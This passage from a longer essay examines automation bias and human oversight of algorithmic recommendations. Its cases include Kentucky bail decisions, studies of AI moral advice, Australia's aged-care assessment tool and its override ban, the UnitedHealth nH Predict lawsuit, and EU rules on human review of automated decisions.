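A recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the decision-maker no new information. The best evidence comes from Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already learn whether a checklist rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the ratings were calculated. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

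Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent. Some of that rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, at 13 and 14 points on a 24-point scale. Scoring on the moderate side raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 percentage points after it.

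The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions at the cut-off by at most 6.2 percentage points, and possibly by as little as 4.6, allowing for the roughly one case in five in which judges had previously ignored the rating. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off got a lenient decision, so this was a large relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent, though most defendants near the cut-off still had to pay or stay in jail.

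Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect for a mistake. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money when

p × M > q × D

Suppose a judge demands money bail when p × M is greater than q × D. Here p is the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be rearrested, M is the blame the judge would then face, q is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and D is the burden on the judge of jailing someone. With invented figures of 10 for M and 2 for q × D, the judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 0.20. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and M falls to 8, the threshold rises to 0.25. The judge now releases a defendant with a risk of 0.22 without demanding money, although the judge's prediction is the same as before.

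The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Albright showed that new information can't account for most of the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points even among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk. But Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey that fits Albright's account better. It found that many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

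Sharing the blame may have improved the Kentucky judges' decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when the judge has been lenient. Judges who fear blame therefore have a reason to be too harsh, and the recommendation weakened that reason. Sharing the blame has no such benefit in the one-bed case. A doctor who follows the tool can blame it if B dies, but a doctor who overrides it takes all the blame if A dies. This gives the doctor a reason to choose A that has nothing to do with either patient.

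### Presumed objectivity

People also give weight to a machine's answer because they assume it is neutral. In a 1998 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 84 students read identical reasoning and judged it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer. This assumption hides the value choices behind a recommendation. Kentucky's legislature wanted more people released, so it set the cut-off for recommending release at 14 points, when 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A judge on the phone heard this policy as a recommendation attached to a risk rating.

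Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether a machine's authority extends to moral dilemmas. They randomly divided 165 people into a control group and three experimental groups of about 41, and gave everyone 18 dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. For 12 of the dilemmas, the experimental groups heard answers that went against commonly accepted norms. The first group heard them from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, the second from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and the third from the same voice with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning added.

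People conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't, by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. They also conformed more to the human group than to the AI that gave no reasons, by 0.83. The difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons was 0.22 and could easily be due to chance. In interviews, people who had heard answers without reasons tended to dismiss the AI as soulless or badly trained. Those who had heard reasons often thought the AI knew more about ethics than they did, but still felt that they had made the decision themselves.

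The actors and the AI seem to have influenced people differently. In the group with the actors, 56 per cent of people's spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People apparently went along with the actors to avoid standing out, whereas the AI's reasons changed what they wrote in private.

A comparison of groups this small could have missed a moderate difference, so it can't show that the two influences are equally strong. The index of conformity is also puzzling. The script was meant to contradict the control group, yet the index counts a small distance from answers derived from that group as conformity. Answers without an argument can also influence people, as ChatGPT's advice did in the earlier experiment, with or without one. Perhaps people give a machine the benefit of the doubt on a single piece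 of advice, but not after a dozen strange answers in a row.

A longer conversation can have effects that outlast it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, each group leaned more than the other towards its own chatbot's approach, by 0.90 standard deviations for rules and 0.98 for consequences. Two weeks later, without further contact, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the first difference fell by about 40%. A life-years tool may have a weaker effect because it doesn't converse, but a doctor may consult it every week for years, which could strengthen the effect.

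### Answers that hide disagreement

A recommendation that names a single action doesn't show which other options came close or that some people would have chosen them. Language models leave out this disagreement even when nobody asks them to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney. Across 14 such choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority's preferred patient. The share ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the eight models included in that comparison.

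The models usually agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, but often weighed the two differently. People generally gave age more importance than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, even one who drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas people sometimes chose the older one in such cases. In cases designed to be controversial, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work, and less to how long the patient had waited.

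People often chose to flip a coin when they could. The models rarely did, and rewording the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney, or that more information was needed, made little difference. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy at predicting new decisions from 58 to 77 per cent. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

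The researchers compare one model with a crowd, even though any one person might also answer consistently, because a hospital would show everybody the same model's answer. If a model recommended A in 59 out of 60 runs, a doctor could easily take this for near-certainty about who should get the bed, when it shows only that the model weighs things consistently. The study did not test how doctors react to such answers, and newer models may show indecision more often.

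### Resistance to machines in moral matters

Many people don't want machines to make moral decisions. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs as well or better. *Robo-investment aversion* reports that Bigman and Gray found this aversion in medical and military decisions with a moral component, even when the machine had not made a mistake. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory study by Gogoll and Uhl in which people were strongly averse to giving an algorithm tasks that affected someone else.

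This aversion weakens when people read the AI's advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, showed 642 participants, in three groups, readers' dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. The first group was asked in advance whose advice they would want, and preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6 per cent of choices. The second group read labelled advice from both the columnist and GPT-4, and preferred the columnist's in 53.2 per cent of choices. The third group read the advice without labels, and preferred the columnist's in 46.3 per cent.

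Part of the first drop may come from the wording, because people who hadn't seen the advice said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, so wording doesn't affect the comparison between them. Knowing the source made people about seven percentage points less likely to choose the AI's advice as more useful. *A moral Turing test* found a similar split. People agreed more with AI-written justifications in complex cases, but they also agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written.

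An AI's argument can change people's moral judgments even if they don't trust AI. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults to judge two dilemmas and then showed them ChatGPT's case against their answers. About 32 per cent reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37 per cent in the other. General trust in AI didn't predict who would change. People were more likely to change if they had low confidence in their first answer or found the question difficult, and both are true of a doctor torn between two options.

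Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended on whether it matched what they already believed and on their attitude to AI. Some doctors on a ward could therefore accept the life-years ranking because it matches their views, while others reject sound predictions because a machine made them.

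### What is wrong with deferring, apart from the errors

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias can be wrong for reasons beyond bad results. They distinguish two forms. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find, which is a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

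Jovchevski and colleagues' first objection to the strong form concerns autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lump in the lung has irregular edges and that the patient smokes. The radiologist believes these signs call for more tests but discharges the patient because the software rated the lump benign, and so acts against their own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the software more. Such a person may still lose autonomy by continuing to trust the software as its errors accumulate. They add that when an institution makes staff write a long justification every time they disagree with the software, staff may eventually stop thinking of themselves as entitled to judge.

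Their other objection is that deferring to the system neglects a duty. A hospital puts a person in charge of grave decisions so that somebody will consider the reasons that apply to this patient. Saying "the system is usually right" gives a reason to trust the system but doesn't explain why this patient should go without care. *Rethinking personhood and agency* makes the related point that people who treat the system as the decision-maker may tolerate harms they would otherwise question.

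The argument is weaker for predictions than for values, since B would presumably want the doctor to use the better estimate of B's chances. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, but one of their own examples shows how hard it is to tell when. In that study, 28 pathology experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. Switching improved the estimate in 29 cases and overturned a correct one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as strong automation bias, although the experts did the same thing in all 67 and couldn't know which switches would help. The label describes the group's switching as a whole better than it describes any single decision, because the switches did more harm than good overall.

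The objection is hard to answer when the question is about values, because accurate predictions don't show that the hospital ought to count years. If a doctor thinks that years lost to a disability shouldn't count against B, yet gives A the bed, the doctor could defend the decision to B's family by citing the hospital's policy, but not by citing the tool's record.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have people record a judgment before they see the output, but they can still be swayed. Tamura and colleagues' participants and the pathologists had already answered, as had the 62 American military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). After three months of working with a robot or a human adviser, the cadets chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 per cent changed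 their answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human.

None of these three studies compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice first, so they don't show how much judging first helps. Some of the changes might have happened without advice, since *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) found that people's moral preferences can shift significantly over time. The main benefit of an early judgment may be the record it leaves. A doctor who has written "B, because the disability shouldn't count" and then switches to A can ask whether the tool supplied a fact, an argument or only a number. This takes a minute or two per case. If it also makes doctors more stubborn, they will reject some advice that would have improved their judgments. Had the pathologists refused to switch, they would have avoided 38 errors but lost 29 improvements.

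Some indirect evidence supports showing several defensible options. Tossell and colleagues gave the cadets a second recommendation, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their judgment after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original one. Much of the first shift therefore seems to have come from hearing only one side. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, but they tested them one after the other, so the cadets may have been weighing both arguments or following the latest. In the one-bed case, the display could show the ranking and the value of λ at which it changes. More options take longer to read, and Jovchevski and colleagues warn that users who face too many challenges to a recommendation may ignore them all.

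A designer could also show predictions without recommending an action. Jovchevski and colleagues review research that found more automation bias when systems recommend an action than when they only support the analysis. The Colorado social workers also did well with only a score. But in Kentucky, dropping the recommendation would probably have put more people in jail.

Explanations are often added to recommendations to help people reject wrong ones. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, several studies found that explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes make them more likely to. In one experiment, explaining why an automated aid might err made people trust it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Venerina and colleagues' results support the same conclusion.

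Other designers want the system to ask questions. Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", which prompt the user to say why a recommendation might be wrong or what it has overlooked. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar argument for moral advisers that encourage reflection instead of giving verdicts. Jovchevski and colleagues cite early research suggesting that such prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but they don't test a reflection machine themselves. They admit that it needs time, which an emergency may not allow, and that staff may learn to click through the prompts. They think it carries less risk of automation bias because it asserts no facts. This seems too optimistic, because a question such as "Have you considered that A would live two years longer?" favours A while asserting very little.

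Samkari and Eskridge (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reflection*, propose "value-recontextualising decision support" and demonstrate it in a simulated wildfire. The system presents a decision again in terms that bring out its moral stakes. If the user now chooses differently, it asks whether the new description revealed something about the situation or whether the user's values have changed. This automates the check of describing B's case in more than one way, and it has the same weakness, which is that whoever writes the descriptions can steer the answer. Samkari and Eskridge hypothesise that people will be more satisfied with decisions that fit their values, even when the outcome is objectively worse. Satisfaction is a reasonable test when users bear the consequences of their own choices, but in a wildfire or an intensive-care unit other people bear them.

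One remedy is to change what people are accountable for. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Accountability for a different part of the task did not help. The Kentucky judges may have felt a less useful pressure, the fear of being blamed for departing from the recommendation. A hospital creates the same pressure if it makes doctors justify every override but never asks why they agreed.

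## Who may depart from a recommendation, and who answers for the result

Some institutions forbid all overrides to prevent bad ones. In Australia, a trained assessor interviews older people who want government-funded help at home and enters their answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets each person's funding level. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept that level for ongoing home support even when they think it is wrong.

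### The Australian home-care tool

The algorithm works in three steps, according to papers that Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It starts with what the person can do unaided. It then accounts for how much of the necessary help they already get. Last, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. The result is a numbered level that determines the person's budget.

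A separate algorithm decides who gets funding soonest. It gives one point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, being homeless or at risk of it, and having waited more than six months in certain rural and remote areas. An urgent need for home support gets two points. Five points make a case urgent, four make it high priority, two or three make it medium, and fewer than two make it standard. These rules appear in the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate from the official who monitors the aged-care system. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were in the queue.

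The points list worked badly for people with motor neurone disease, which can very quickly take away the ability to move, swallow and breathe. Someone with the disease who lived with a partner, could think clearly and needed help urgently might get only two points, enough for medium priority. In June 2026 the government amended the rules to give five points to anyone with that diagnosis. This was a new rule rather than equity in Aristotle's sense, so it doesn't help someone with a different disease that progresses just as fast.

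The Inspector-General also objects to the order of the steps that set the funding level. Physical abilities count first, so a person with dementia who can still wash and dress may be on course for a low level before the algorithm factors in whether they can safely do either alone. If the programme is meant to help people according to need, physical ability is a poor proxy for it, much as cost was a poor proxy for sickness in the American health software.

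The trial data give some reason to check this complaint. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a pilot that began in April 2023, and hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review them. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them to. The consultants also advised that a system intended for funding should run for a while before it affects anyone's money. They did not examine whether the system would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker, because that was outside their brief.

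An assessor can still override the software to recommend short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care, or to recommend residential care for someone who isn't also getting ongoing home support. An assessor can't move a person from level 3 to level 4. The software still has an override function that prompts for a reason, and the department told assessment organisations that it would monitor its use and raise any use outside the guidance with them. If the assessment contains an error, an official has 42 days to request a correction. An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask in writing for a review.

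The department defends the ban on overrides on grounds of law, consistency and equity. It reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as defining each level so exactly that nobody has the power to approve a different one. That is a good reason for an assessor to comply, but the government wrote the rule, so it can't justify keeping the rule this way. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, senators learned at a hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

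The argument from consistency is better. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, argued that a fair system has to apply the same rules to everyone. Funding is also limited, so an assessor who is generous to one person may make someone else wait longer. But the ban leaves assessors considerable discretion, because they still decide how to record what a person can do. An assessor could skew the answers to get the level they think is right. An open override would at least leave a record that others could check.

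### What the reviews and inquiries found

Requests for review rose from about 14 a month to about 140. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained.

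Among the 224 requests where the department either affirmed or changed the decision, 59 per cent led to a change. People ask for a review when they already suspect a mistake, so this figure doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. That doesn't show that the tool is usually right, because a frail person with dementia may not know that reviews exist. The industry body Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, but these don't show how often mistakes happen.

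On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool. Its sponsors were the Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would also require the government to explain to people how the tool had contributed to their result, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment. The governing Labor Party voted against it, and assessors still could not override the tool in late November. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister instead promised a government mechanism under which assessment organisations would refer cases the tool had misjudged to the head of the department. The Inspector-General thinks this falls well short of an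 independent clinical decision.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had already argued in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) covers the Ombudsman's report on the home-care tool, released on 26 October 2026. The report's main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The public couldn't tell from the available information how an assessor's entries led to a result. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that used automation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. One was for plain explanations, a route to review and published algorithms, and the other was for a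 body to audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct, or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. The report is therefore good evidence that the department ran the system badly, but it doesn't show whether assessors would do better than the algorithm. The department pointed to its 2023 trials and to later assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

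The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who sign off assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this. A month later, a Senate committee also backed letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee's interim report called for immediate legislation and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The inquiry was due to report on 24 November, according to the Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*.

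The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due in the first half of 2027. The independent review could matter more than the new route, because an error in the formula affects people whose cases are not considered exceptional.

### Four designs

Institutions can forbid staff to depart from a recommendation, let them override it if they record their reasons, have them refer doubtful cases to a panel, or leave it to the person affected to appeal. Debate in Australia has mostly been about whether to have an override.

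Suppose a tool sets funding levels for 1,000 people and puts 50 of them too low and nobody too high. These figures are invented, as are the following assumptions:

- If assessors can override, they rightly raise 40 of the 50, and wrongly raise 60 people whose levels were correct.
- If they can only refer cases, they refer the same 100 people, and a panel raises 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60.
- If people have to appeal, 5 of the 50 do so and 4 succeed.

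| Design | Fairness between cases | The unusual case | Levels too low | Levels too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | The same entries always give the same level | Gets no help unless someone changes the rule | 50 | 0 |
| Override with recorded reasons | Depends on the assessor, though records can reveal patterns | Gets help at once if the assessor notices | 10 | 60 |
| Escalation to a panel | One group applies one standard to every referral | Gets help after a delay | 14 | 6 |
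| Individual appeal | Favours people who can complain | Gets help only if someone appeals | 46 | 0 |

The override produces the most mistakes but leaves the fewest people with too little care. Compared with no override, it corrects 40 levels that were too low but adds 60 that are too high. On these figures, it is worth having if a level that is too low is more than one and a half times as bad as one that is too high. Most people would probably think it is, since too little care can put someone in hospital, while too much wastes money. But if the budget is fixed, giving 60 people too much care may keep others waiting with none.

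Aged Care Insite describes the Senate bill as letting assessors override the tool when it has underestimated a person's needs, while Liao describes a broader power to vary any result that assessors judge clinically wrong. An override that can only raise levels protects people from underestimation, the more serious mistake, but it also increases spending. A government that adopts one should budget for the increase, or the overrides will make the queue longer.

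Overrides can treat similar people unequally even when each one looks generous. For example, an assessor may more readily notice the needs of someone whose articulate daughter is in the room. Nobody could have seen the racial pattern in the Kentucky judges' overrides from a single hearing. Recording the reasons for overrides helps only if somebody reads them. If thirty assessors override the tool because it gives dementia too little weight, the department should change the formula, which would also help people whose own assessors didn't override it.

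The panel does best in the table because it is assumed to be careful, but it also makes 100 people wait. The Inspector-General reports a median of 347 days between applying for ongoing home support and starting to receive it, so another month or two could do real harm. A panel's independence also matters. The minister's plan sends difficult cases to the head of the department that runs the programme, who has a reason to worry about its cost.

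Appeals are the weakest of the three remedies for someone with an unusual case, though they are the cheapest to offer. The Inspector-General argues that relying on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, especially those who are vulnerable or have lived through trauma in institutions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. Judging by the figures, review can't replace oversight. Appeals are still worth keeping alongside another design, because assessors can make mistakes too. They are also a condition of accountability for reasonableness.

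A department could combine the override with the panel. An assessor's override would take effect at once, and a panel would later check a sample of decisions, including some where the assessor had agreed with the tool. The person being assessed would not have to wait for the panel, and the panel would tell assessors if they were often wrong. This would cost more than a ban, and Australia has not tried it.

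### An override that exists only on paper

A formal power to depart from a recommendation is worth little if staff are afraid to use it. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that staff were afraid to depart from the estimates of nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, who include the estates of deceased patients, also allege that UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary.

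According to the complaint, managers expected staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who departed from it risked discipline or dismissal. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. Staff working to such a target would have no real power to override the prediction.

The complaint also alleges that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The plaintiffs treat the reversal rate as an error rate, but it has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is more worrying, because if hardly anyone appeals, an insurer can lose nearly every appeal and still keep most of the money it saved by refusing to pay.

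UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The company says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

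Discretion can also disappear without any pressure from managers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated an Australian welfare system that cancelled job seekers' payments. The responsible department had developed a change in the law but did not carry it into its own policies and processes. Finding out whether staff can override a tool therefore requires looking beyond the rules to how often they do, and what happened to those who did.

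### What European law asks of the human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own point of view and contest the decision.

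Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, an institution can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Australian law is different, but the home-care tool would probably fail this test. The minister stressed that an official signs off each classification, but that official can't choose a different one.

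In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the woman would have had nobody to question, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

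The ruling makes the label "decision support" less useful as a defence. Suppose a European hospital buys the life-years tool from the one-bed case, and its doctors follow the ranking 99 times out of 100. A court could find that the ranking was the decision, even though a doctor signed every form. But the court would have to ask why the doctors agreed with the tool. Doctors who examine both patients and usually reach the same answer as the tool do not draw on it in the same way as doctors who accept its ranking without examining either patient.

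Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and triaging patients in emergency care, so it might well cover a European version of either the home-care tool or the bed tool.

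Those duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move it to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws of this kind may do harm. Green compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave. The policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research mostly finds that they can't do so reliably. An oversight rule can then reassure the public about a flawed system and give the agency a reason to keep using it. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the overseer.

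Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges supports much of this, but the Colorado child-protection trial is evidence against it. Green's proposal is consistent with both results because it requires evidence about the particular tool and the staff who use it. The proposal would also be a useful warning to the Australian Senate, since letting assessors override the algorithm again could calm the public while the algorithm still gives physical ability priority over dementia whenever an assessor doesn't object.

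But Green's argument does not justify a ban on overrides. People who are bad at catching errors in general may still catch glaring ones, and a ban would stop them from correcting even those. The sensible response to weak oversight is to find out how to strengthen it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addressed this in its 2025 *TechDispatch* on human oversight. It treats oversight as real only where people have the information to judge an output, the authority and practical means to change it, and working conditions that let them do both. An assessor who has a legal right to override but handles forty cases a day without access to the formula would not meet that standard.

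### When nobody seems to be responsible

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they understand how it behaves and can control it. The maker of a drill is to blame for its faults, and the user for misusing it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to hold either responsible, and that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

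The gap looks much smaller for the tools in this field. The life-years tool applies a fixed formula, and a person chose to have it count years. The Australian algorithm is also a fixed set of rules and equations. A member of the department's staff wrote in October 2025 that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later the Ombudsman said it would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a formula that is simple to the department can still be opaque to people outside it. If people can't find out who is responsible for a bad result, it is because the department hasn't told them enough, and it can fix that.

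Several philosophers doubt that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility takes several forms, so people can still demand an explanation or impose consequences when nobody had full control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think the gaps are real, but argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of them. It can be unclear who is to blame, who can explain a decision, who must answer to the public, and who has a duty to prevent the next failure. This view seems more useful for a hospital. Even if nobody was to blame for a wrong prediction about B, someone should be able to explain it to B's family, and someone should have the job of preventing another.

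John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that it may sometimes be good to let a machine make a choice that sacrifices an important claim whatever one does. Making such choices is a heavy psychological burden, and if a machine decides, nobody has to carry the responsibility. A doctor who has turned away a patient like B every week for a year might agree. But B's family would have nobody to question, and the doctor's relief doesn't remove the moral remainder, since B still needs care. It would be better to relieve the doctor by having the hospital take responsibility for its published policy, which protects the doctor from blame and still gives the family someone to question.

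### When the wrong person is responsible

People can also be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, according to Elish, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation that years of automated flying had poorly prepared them for. Public discussion focused on their mistakes.

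Elish's idea can excuse too much if people treat every operator as a victim. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. It is fair to blame the driver for looking at a phone, but Elish's idea gives reason to be suspicious that only the driver was prosecuted when investigators had also found failures at the company.

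The Australian officials who sign off classifications have a much better excuse. They must accept the tool's level, so they can't fairly be blamed when it is too low, even though their names are on the decisions. They may still be at fault if they record something carelessly or don't mention that the person can request a review. Restoring the override would give assessors the power to prevent a mistake and make them answerable for not using it, so they would also need enough time and information to use it well.

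In the one-bed case, different people can answer for different parts of the decision. The committee that chose to count life-years should defend that choice to B's family. The designers should answer for predictions that turn out worse than they promised, and the staff who entered B's record should answer for any errors in it. The doctor is responsible for noticing what a careful doctor would have noticed in the time available, and the hospital is responsible for how much time the doctor had. Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of what the tool recommended, what the doctor knew and who had the power to decide otherwise.

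The public still has no such record for a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. These causes have not been established, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

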